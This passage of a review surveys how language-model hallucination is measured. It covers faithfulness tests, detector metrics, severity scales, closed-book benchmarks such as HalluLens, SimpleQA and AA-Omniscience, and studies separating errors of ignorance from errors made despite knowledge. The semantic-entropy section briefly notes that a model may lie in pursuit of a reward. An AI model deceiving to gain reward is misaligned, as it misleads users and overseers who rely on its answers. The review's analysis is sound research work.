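The false documents are the most controversial part, because a model that corrects one is scored as unfaithful. Given the document in which the moon is made of marshmallows, a model would lose points for answering that the moon is made of rock.

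The best argument for this scoring is that a false document shows where an answer came from. If a document gives 2021 as the year the Ebola vaccine was approved, an answer of "2021" almost certainly comes from the document, and "2019" almost certainly comes from the model's weights. With an accurate document, both sources would lead to "2019", so the answer would not show which one the model used.

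People often give a model a document because it is newer or more specialised than the model's training data. A model whose training data end in 2023 could replace accurate information from a report about the 2024 Olympics with an outdated answer. The model has no simple way to distinguish this case from one in which the document is wrong. If a lawyer asks what a contract says, an answer that silently changes one of its terms misreports the contract, even if the new term would make more sense.

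But many people ask questions about documents because they want to know the truth. A model that repeats a false claim passes the test but misleads these users, and training a model to score well could make it more likely to repeat mistakes and deliberate misinformation. The most helpful answer may be one that reports the document's claim and warns that it is wrong, but a pass-or-fail score cannot fully reward that answer. Belikova and Rykov also caution that performance on artificially constructed tests, among which they include FaithEval, does not necessarily carry over to errors that arise naturally.

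Whether the scoring is fair depends largely on how the question is worded. In Bang and colleagues' example of the Olympics on Mars, "Paris" is wrong because the user asks what the document says. If the user had simply asked where the Games took place, "Paris" would be right, and marking it as an error would only show that the model answered from its training rather than from the document. Bang and colleagues note that developers must decide whether following instructions or factuality matters more in a given application. Results on false documents are therefore useful for finding out which source a model follows, but less useful as a general measure of quality.

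### Why detector scores do not transfer

Belikova and Rykov's meta-study offers a more general account of why results differ between tests. They treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the test together. In slightly simplified notation, a detector *d* receives an input *x*, an output *y* and the available evidence *E*, such as a document. Its score on a test *B* is:

*S*(*d*; *B*) = average of *μ*(*Π*(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)), *ℓ*) over the examples in *B*

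Here *ℓ* is the annotators' label for an example, *Π* converts the detector's result into the kind of label the test uses, and *μ* is the metric that compares the two labels. For HHEM, *Π* could be the cut-off that turns a score of 0.2 into "hallucinated". If *μ* measures accuracy, the detector gets 1 for this example when the annotators also chose "hallucinated" and 0 when they didn't. The average over all examples is its accuracy on that test.

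Only *d* belongs to the detector. The test supplies the examples, the labels and the metric, and *Π* depends on both the detector and the test. Changing any of these three parts of the test can change the same detector's score. A statement such as "this detector is 85% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test, and two scores are directly comparable only if their tests are sufficiently alike in all three.

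The errors in these datasets came about in different ways. RAGTruth collected errors that models made while doing an ordinary task. PsiloQA, another dataset, withholds the text a model needs to answer its questions, which encourages unsupported additions. HaluEval has a model write hallucinated answers on purpose. A detector that spots additions well but often misses contradictions could do well on PsiloQA and badly on FaithEval's false documents. The proportions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors in such datasets partly reflect how researchers built them, so they are poor evidence of how often models make each type in normal use.

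The conversion *Π* is also easier from words to whole responses than the reverse. If a detector marks single words, a program can count any sentence or response with a marked word as hallucinated. But a verdict on a whole response does not show which words are wrong, so a detector like HHEM cannot be evaluated on a test that requires spans unless someone adds a step to locate the error.

Belikova and Rykov illustrate the effect of the annotation unit and metric with a single prediction. They compare it with annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and its score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00. This is one constructed example, not an estimate of how much scores typically vary, but the Ebola sentence shows how such differences arise. Suppose a detector marks "2021" in the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021", while the annotator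 marked everything from "approved" to the end. The metrics then give very different results:

| Metric | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | The boundaries differ. |
| Character F1 | 0.18 | The detector found 4 of the 40 marked characters and marked nothing else. |
| Sentence accuracy | 1 | Both flagged the sentence. |

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's marking that is correct (here 100%), and recall is the share of the annotator's marking that the detector found (here 10%). Most people would probably say the detector found the error.

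Human annotators also often disagree in this way. In the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which contains 1,665 sets of markings by individual annotators, Belikova and Rykov found 6,280 pairs of markings that differed. Of these, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that one annotator's spans lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of spans. The annotators in these pairs may well have agreed on what was wrong and disagreed only about how much text to mark.

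Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings with the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked, and also with all the text that any of them had marked. The exact-match score was 0.29 in the first comparison and 0.07 in the second. The character F1 score fell less, from 0.65 to 0.57.

They propose another metric, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit for a narrow span inside a wider one. With the same change of reference, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.75. The Ebola detector would also get a perfect score. But a detector can get one by marking a single character in each span. When Belikova and Rykov tried this, the marked characters made up only 3.1% of the annotated text. They therefore recommend reporting the metric together with one that measures overlap, which seems right, since neither is enough alone.

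### Severity and harm

None of these scores measures how serious an error is. RAGTruth's "subtle" and "evident" labels come closest to a scale of severity, but a subtle error could do more damage than an evident one because readers may be less likely to notice it. FaithBench's "benign" label covers only errors that annotators find acceptable.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, graded severity directly. They gave three tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States and asked the kinds of questions a reporter might ask. The tools were ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. One of the researchers annotated every sentence of the 40 responses with a three-level scale from Rawte and colleagues:

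- mild, for questionable details added to otherwise correct information;
- moderate, for claims that are clearly false but plausible;
- alarming, for content that is fundamentally distorted or invented.

Twelve of the 40 responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Half of the individual errors were moderate, 14% were alarming, and the rest, about a third, were mild. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. The researchers acknowledge that these percentages are rough, since they come from so few responses and one annotator.

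The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added unsupported remarks about a document, such as that it was written for a general audience, or presented someone's opinion as fact. If a document reports that a senator considers TikTok dangerous and a response states that TikTok is dangerous, the hallucination is extrinsic under the 2022 rule because the document neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Under the 2020 rule it is intrinsic because the material comes from the document. Neither label shows an editor that the response dropped the attribution to the senator.

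Nearly all the errors fell into the "miscellaneous" category of Rawte and colleagues' scheme, and Hagar and colleagues argue that existing classifications need new categories for journalism. One category they want, for opinion stated as fact, already existed in TofuEval, a 2024 test of dialogue summaries.

The three grades also measure how far a claim departs from the evidence, not the consequences of believing it. A dropped attribution, which might look mild, could matter a great deal if a newspaper printed the senator's accusation as its own.

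Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, object more broadly that the usual categories, including intrinsic and extrinsic, describe how an output relates to a reference but not how it relates to the reader. A reader may notice and ignore a hedged extrinsic hallucination but act on one that the model states confidently. Both errors get the same label, although only the second does harm. Müller and colleagues also cite research in which help from a language model made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

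This is a fair criticism of using the labels to estimate harm, though not of using them to find unsupported claims. Harm depends on whether the reader believes the error, what the reader does next and how much is at stake. Comparing an output with a document cannot show any of these.

Müller and colleagues propose a questionnaire with ten statements, which users rate after working with a model. It covers factual accuracy, the reliability of sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation, and how well the model responds to guidance. In their study, 193 participants wrote prompts designed to provoke hallucinations and completed 386 questionnaires, which took about four minutes each on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the models at 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether sources could be verified, and 0.09 for not being deceptive. The participants were thus more troubled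 by how hard the answers were to trace and how confidently the models presented them than by their accuracy.

The questionnaire records how reliable an answer seems, so it does not measure harm either. A person who believes a falsehood may well rate it as reliable, so the most misleading errors could receive the best ratings. Müller and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were true, and they state that nobody has yet compared the questionnaire's scores with an objective measure of hallucination.

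## Tests that supply no document, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can rarely see a model's training data, so they need a substitute for it to test extrinsic hallucination in *HalluLens*'s sense. In that paper, Bang and colleagues use facts from Wikipedia, which most advanced models probably saw in training. They also use invented names, because no training text can contain answers to questions about them.

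They ran three tasks of this kind on 13 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and ten open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. All 13 date from 2024, so their scores do not describe current models, but the arithmetic behind the scores also applies to newer tests.

### Short questions from Wikipedia

The first task, PreciseWikiQA, consists of 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A program writes a new set for each evaluation, so developers cannot train a model on the questions in advance. It works as follows:

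1. The program starts from 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality and sorts them into ten bins by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when other pages can reach a page through fewer links. Bang and colleagues expect facts from poorly connected pages to be harder, because they probably appear less often in training text.
2. It draws 500 pages from each bin and picks a random section of each page.
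3. A language model writes a question that the section answers in a word or phrase. In a separate step, it answers the question from the section, which gives the reference answer. The program discards questions that the section cannot answer or whose answers exceed ten words.
4. The model under test receives only the question.
5. A judge, Llama-3.1-70B, decides whether the response declines to answer. If it doesn't, the judge marks it correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two count as hallucinations.

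In manual checks, 97.2% of a sample of reference answers were correct, and the judge was right about 96% of the time. These errors are small compared with the differences between models. But the judge also graded its own answers and those of other Llama models, and an overall accuracy figure would not reveal a bias towards them.

Bang and colleagues report three rates:

- The false refusal rate is the share of all questions that the model declines. They call these refusals false because the answers are on Wikipedia, so the model should know them.
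- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model does answer.
- The correct answer rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

The hallucination rate leaves out declined questions, so it does not show how many wrong answers a user would get. If *R* is the false refusal rate and *H* the hallucination rate, then:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − *R*) × *H*

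GPT-4o declined to answer 4.13% of the questions and got 45.15% of the rest wrong, so it got about 43% of all questions wrong (0.9587 × 0.4515). Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, declined 83.09% and got 48.37% of the rest wrong, or only about 8% of all questions (0.1691 × 0.4837). The table gives percentages for these and four other models, with the last column calculated from the formula.

| Model | Declined | Wrong, of those answered | Correct, of all | Wrong, of all |
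|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 24.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 24.2 | 74.7 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B have similar hallucination rates, but a user who asked each of them 100 questions would get about 53 correct and 43 wrong answers from GPT-4o, and only about 9 correct and 8 wrong from Llama. Which of the 13 models ranks first also depends on the measure. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate, and Llama-3.1-8B gave the fewest wrong answers.

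Leaving out refusals makes a cautious model look better, as it does on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-4o's rate covers nearly the whole test, while Llama-3.1-8B's covers only the 17% of questions it answered, presumably the easier ones. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to Llama-3.1-8B, declined only 14% of the questions and got 85% of the others wrong.

### Longer answers

The second task, LongWiki, has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. Bang and colleagues took the prompts only from the five easier bins, because models would decline so many prompts on obscure topics that there would be too little text to judge.

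Llama-3.1-405B splits each response into claims. A program then looks for Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the prompt and selects the five passages most similar to each claim. The same model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by those passages.

Precision is the share of claims with support. A model could get high precision by writing a single safe sentence, so the researchers also compute recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32. If a response contains 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 16 of them, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is about 62%.

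GPT-4o did best, with an average precision of 71% and an F1 score of 76%. The judge found no support for almost three in ten of its claims, even on fairly well-known topics. The other models' precision ranged from 38% to 65%. Llama-3.1-8B declined 23% of these prompts, far fewer than in PreciseWikiQA, perhaps partly because LongWiki leaves out the obscure pages.

A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be consistent with the training data. A model could have learned a true detail about the cyclone from a newspaper article, and that detail would fail the check if Wikipedia omits it. The program can also miss the passage that supports a claim. Both problems would make models appear to hallucinate more than they do.

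### Invented names

The third task, NonExistentRefusal, tests whether models respond that they have no information about something that does not exist. For 8,000 prompts, a program swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the new names were not in the original databases. One such name was "Penapis lusitanica", for an animal. For another 1,950 prompts, language models made up businesses, events and product brands, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and the researchers searched the web to check that the names were unused.

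The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts for which the model treats the invented thing as real. The average over the two groups of names was 7% for Llama-3.1-405B, 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, 42% for GPT-4o and 86% for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o, which did best on LongWiki, ranked tenth on this test.

Every model accepted more of the swapped names than of the made-up businesses, events and brands. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the swapped names and 19% of the others. A swapped species name may still contain a real genus, so a model could say something true about the genus while wrongly accepting the species.

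A model can have a low rate without detecting false names. The Gemma models declined questions about medicines whether or not the medicine existed. A high rate can include answers with clear warnings. One Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often expressed more uncertainty in this way even when they accepted a name.

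### Causes assigned by the kind of question

Bang and colleagues classify the two Wikipedia tasks as tests of modelling errors because they assume the training data contained the answers. They classify NonExistentRefusal as a test of knowledge gaps. They therefore attribute each error to a cause based on the kind of question, without examining the error itself.

Most developers probably trained on Wikipedia, but a model does not learn every fact in its training data. One question in PreciseWikiQA is who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". If the name appeared only a few times in the training text, the model may never have learned it. A wrong answer would then come from a knowledge gap. Declining would be the right response, although *HalluLens* would count it as a false refusal.

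The results suggest that such gaps are common. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on questions from poorly connected pages, and the Llama and Claude models declined more of the hardest questions. We would expect both patterns if the models had learned fewer of the obscure facts. In their own list of causes, Bang and colleagues put rare facts under limited knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with treating all errors in PreciseWikiQA as modelling errors.

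There is nothing to know about an invented name, so differences in knowledge can't explain why the 13 models' false acceptance rates ranged from 7% to 86%. The rates most likely differ because some models decline to answer more readily than others. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41% of the names, while Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, accepted 24%. Llama-3.3-70B also declined far fewer of the Wikipedia questions than Llama-3.1-70B did (20% against 52%).

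Bang and colleagues also grouped the invented businesses and events by how often books mention the city or country in the prompt. They report that models were least likely to accept the inventions as real when the place was mentioned with medium frequency. But they then explain why models should hallucinate more about those places, so the comparison does not clarify the causes.

### SimpleQA and its shorter successor

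OpenAI's SimpleQA also asks short closed-book questions, but it aims to measure factuality. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One annotator wrote each question and another answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the questions still have problems, such as ambiguous wording or sources that disagree.

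Annotators for SimpleQA could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Error rates on the test are therefore high by design and do not measure how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions.

A judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, *F*, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted. If *C* is the number of correct answers, *A* the number of attempts and *N* the number of questions, the score simplifies to:

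*F* = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

This formula encourages guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the attempt also adds 2*p* to the numerator on average, so *F* tends to rise whenever *p* exceeds *F*/2. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so it would have gained from answering any question on which its chance of being right was above about 19%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward guessing, but they mention a higher threshold, 50%.

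They also describe a score without this loophole, in which a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, though, and a medical service might use a much larger one than a quiz app.

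SimpleQA can also help show how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the answer roughly matched its accuracy.

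*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original contained many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded, and some of its reference answers were wrong. Haas and colleagues also removed 809 questions to respect the wishes of source-page publishers who restrict how AI developers can use their content. This may also have removed some facts that models had little chance to learn. Like the original, the new test favours difficult questions.

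The marking also changed, so that a response listing several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted. This stops a model from scoring by listing guesses. The judge ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. If a question asked when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, a response that gave the correct year and invented a three-dose schedule would count as correct.

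The table shows results for five models from 2025, in percent. The share of wrong answers is the share of attempts minus the share of correct answers. The last column, which Haas and colleagues do not use, shows the effect of a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | *F* | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
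| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 | −5.8 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same *F* score, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If one point is subtracted for each wrong answer, their scores differ by 44 points. These results concern only what models can recall. Haas and colleagues report that models answer nearly all the questions correctly when they can use tools such as web search.

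### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the one-point penalty into its own test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and keeps those that are difficult for current models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

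The tested model gets no documents or tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. PreciseWikiQA gives the model only the question, so a model that guesses on that test is not ignoring such an instruction.

A judge model sorts responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. An answer of "25" to the question about coke counts as partially correct, because the reference answer is 24.8. Two scores follow:

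Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This hallucination rate differs from the one in *HalluLens*. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all the questions a model attempts. Jackson and colleagues divide them by all the questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. Applying both formulas to the PreciseWikiQA results shows how much this matters:

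| Model | Rate as defined in *HalluLens* | Rate as defined in AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 9% |

The *HalluLens* rate estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given it, which is what someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know. The AA-Omniscience rate estimates how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, so it is more useful to a developer who wants a model to admit ignorance.

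The AA-Omniscience rate also favours models that decline almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking from 2026 by Artificial Analysis. It must have declined, or answered only partially, 99% of the questions it did not get right. The index has a milder form of the same problem. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues point this out, but add that no tested model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

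Only three models scored above 0 at launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% correctly, but with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. By these figures, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise attributed the strong results of Anthropic's models to low hallucination rates, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy.

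General ability did not predict the results well. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, outscored newer and more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. It had also been one of the more cautious models in *HalluLens*. Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience to its general index of model intelligence, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than Grok 4. Its score of 13 implies that it answered about 40% wrongly. When the most reliable model by this index did not give a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one rather than declining to answer.

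Scores rose sharply in 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its index score means that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declines or only partially answers the other 37% or so.

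Carbon gives only slightly more correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but far fewer wrong ones. The two models were tested on different sets of questions, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. Because the easy questions were removed, Carbon may well have much more factual knowledge than its predecessor. Still, much of its higher score seems to come from declining questions that Gemini 3 Pro would have answered wrongly.

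Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index score of 46 implies wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, more than four times Carbon's share. It would suit a user who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them, while Carbon would suit a user who cannot check the answers.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on the index. It must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, because a higher accuracy would have put it ahead of Fable 5.1. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon "least likely to hallucinate", but Carbon leads only on the index, which combines right and wrong answers, and not on hallucination rate or accuracy. The article also treats Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that the best models are far from reliable, although most of the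 missing points come from questions Carbon declined or only partly answered.

Developers could raise their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, but this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991).

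### Factuality or extrinsic hallucination?

Bang and colleagues set two conditions for a test of extrinsic hallucination. The answers must be in the training data, and the scoring must account for refusals. The first condition does not apply to questions about invented things, because the correct response to those is to decline.

| Test | Are the answers in the training data? | Does the scoring account for refusals? | What it measures |
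|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Probably, since all come from Wikipedia | Yes, with a separate rate | Extrinsic hallucination, with Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data |
| LongWiki | Probably, though other training text may support more claims | Yes, with a separate rate | Mostly support from Wikipedia |
| NonExistentRefusal | No, by design | Yes, refusal is the correct response | Extrinsic hallucination about invented things |
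| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Mostly | Yes, but guessing can raise the main score | Factuality, with possible use as a substitute for PreciseWikiQA |
| AA-Omniscience | Not necessarily | Yes, refusals cost nothing | Factuality |

SimpleQA nearly meets both conditions, because Wikipedia is a source for about 80% of its questions. Bang and colleagues suggest measuring extrinsic hallucination by the share of attempted SimpleQA questions that a model gets wrong. They found that this measure ranks models much as PreciseWikiQA does, as one would expect for stable facts.

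FACTS Parametric, the companion to Google DeepMind's test of document-based answers, meets the first condition more strictly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that Wikipedia must support every answer, so that the test covers knowledge a model probably saw during training. The test's questions also reflect topics many users ask about, while SimpleQA's tend to be obscure.

Jackson and colleagues explicitly distinguish AA-Omniscience from tests of whether a model contradicts its input or training data. They check answers against authoritative sources, so a wrong answer counts against a model even if the training data contained the same mistake. The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience can therefore include errors that *HalluLens* would exclude.

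The difference is greatest for popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, an older test, uses questions likely to elicit falsehoods that people often write. Bang and colleagues argue that it measures factuality and is hard to use as a test of extrinsic hallucination, because the training data often support the false answers. They also doubt that it measures factuality well, because they found that more than 200 of the Llama-3.1-405B answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the whole test, could have been correct.

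Reports that collect many tests tend not to make these distinctions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard together under "Factuality and Truthfulness". Both publish a "hallucination rate", but Vectara's measures faithfulness to an article, so a 4% rate on one test isn't comparable to a 4% rate on the other.

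## Experiments on whether the model had the knowledge, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a user asks two models when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, and both answer "2018". The first model never learned the date. The second gives the correct year, 2019, when the user words the question differently. If a label depends only on the output and a reference, both answers must get the same one, and under the 2022 rule both are extrinsic. But a developer might correct the second model by changing its prompt, while the first has to get the date from somewhere else or decline to answer.

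Since 2024, several groups have tried to tell such cases apart by repeating a question, rephrasing it or changing the text around it, and recording whether the right answer ever appears.

### Asking the same question ten times

The smallest possible change is to keep the prompt and randomly sample the answer again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to find what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

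Farquhar et al. (2024) distinguish confabulations from errors that look similar but have other causes. A model may repeat a misconception it learned in training, "lie" in pursuit of a reward, or make a systematic mistake in reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these "hallucination".

Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
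3. A program estimates the probability *P*(*c* | *x*) of each group *c* for the question *x* and computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

*SE*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*)

If the model's token probabilities are not available, the share of the ten answers in each group can be used as the group's probability. Ten differently worded answers that all give 2019 have a semantic entropy of 0. Five answers of 2019, three of 2018 and two of 2015 have a semantic entropy of about 1.03. Entropy calculated from the exact wording would also be high in the first case, even though all ten answers give the same year.

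Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, biology and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

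These scores cover all wrong answers, including the consistent ones that the method is not designed to catch. A classifier trained to recognise errors of any kind reached only 0.687, which Farquhar and colleagues take as evidence that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have been weak.

They also attribute the errors their method detects to a lack of knowledge, but the experiment does not establish this. A model that names the right target of sotorasib in some attempts may well have learned it. When they asked Llama 2 about the protein STARD10, it gave a different function almost every time, from controlling cell division to breaking down fats, which looks much more like guessing. Both questions produce high entropy, so finding out whether the model had the knowledge requires a separate test beyond resampling, which only shows that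 an answer is unstable.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built such a test. They separate errors of ignorance, which they call HK−, from errors a model makes despite having the knowledge, called HK+. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The model answers a question six times after a neutral prompt with three worked examples. One answer uses the most probable token at every step, and the other five involve some randomness. If none of the six is right, the researchers label the question HK−. If all six are right, they conclude that the model knows the answer.
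2. For the questions it knows, the model answers again after a different prompt. A wrong answer is now HK+.

The researchers set aside questions with one to five right answers. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with this procedure, using questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. The table shows the share of known questions that the three models got wrong after each kind of prompt.

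| Text added before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typos, about a weak student who only has to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Wrong answers in the prompt caused the most errors, but even an instruction to be accurate caused some. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

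Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors without supplying any facts, by starting each prompt with a sentence asking for answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made when the model had the knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors made when it lacked the knowledge.

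Part of that difference follows from how they chose the questions. The model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times under another prompt, so almost any change of prompt gives it a good chance of returning to the right answer. The instruction that corrected errors is also nearly the same as one that had caused them. The result supports the claim that these errors are recoverable, but it is little evidence of whether this particular instruction makes models more accurate.

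### Adding certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reused the test of knowledge but addressed this weakness differently. It also replaced the prompts containing wrong answers with ordinary ones that human raters judged neutral, such as requests for help modelled on real conversations. The three models still got between 4% and 14% of known questions wrong.

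Their remedy, called steering, changes the model's internal values while it answers. The researchers recorded these values for right and wrong answers, calculated the average difference, and added a multiple of it during later answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right one. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors made from ignorance. This is better evidence for the distinction than another prompt would be. But steering should have corrected almost no errors made from ignorance, so the test probably assigns some questions to the wrong group.

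Errors of ignorance were much more common than errors despite knowledge. Llama answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and never answered 30.6% correctly. After the ordinary prompts, it got 5.2% of the known questions wrong, or about 3.4% of all questions. If it also missed all the questions it had never answered correctly, errors despite knowledge made up about a tenth of its errors on these two groups of questions. The same calculation gives 8% to 10% for the three models on TriviaQA and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions.

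The new part of *HACK* is a second property, certainty, which gives four types of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers measured certainty from the model's probabilities, not from how confident its answers sounded. They used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

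Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, 9% to 43% were above the certainty cut-off, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These percentages exclude errors due to ignorance, which were the larger group. The errors above the cut-off were more likely than randomly selected errors to recur when the researchers changed the prompt, so they are unlikely to be mere noise from an imperfect measure.

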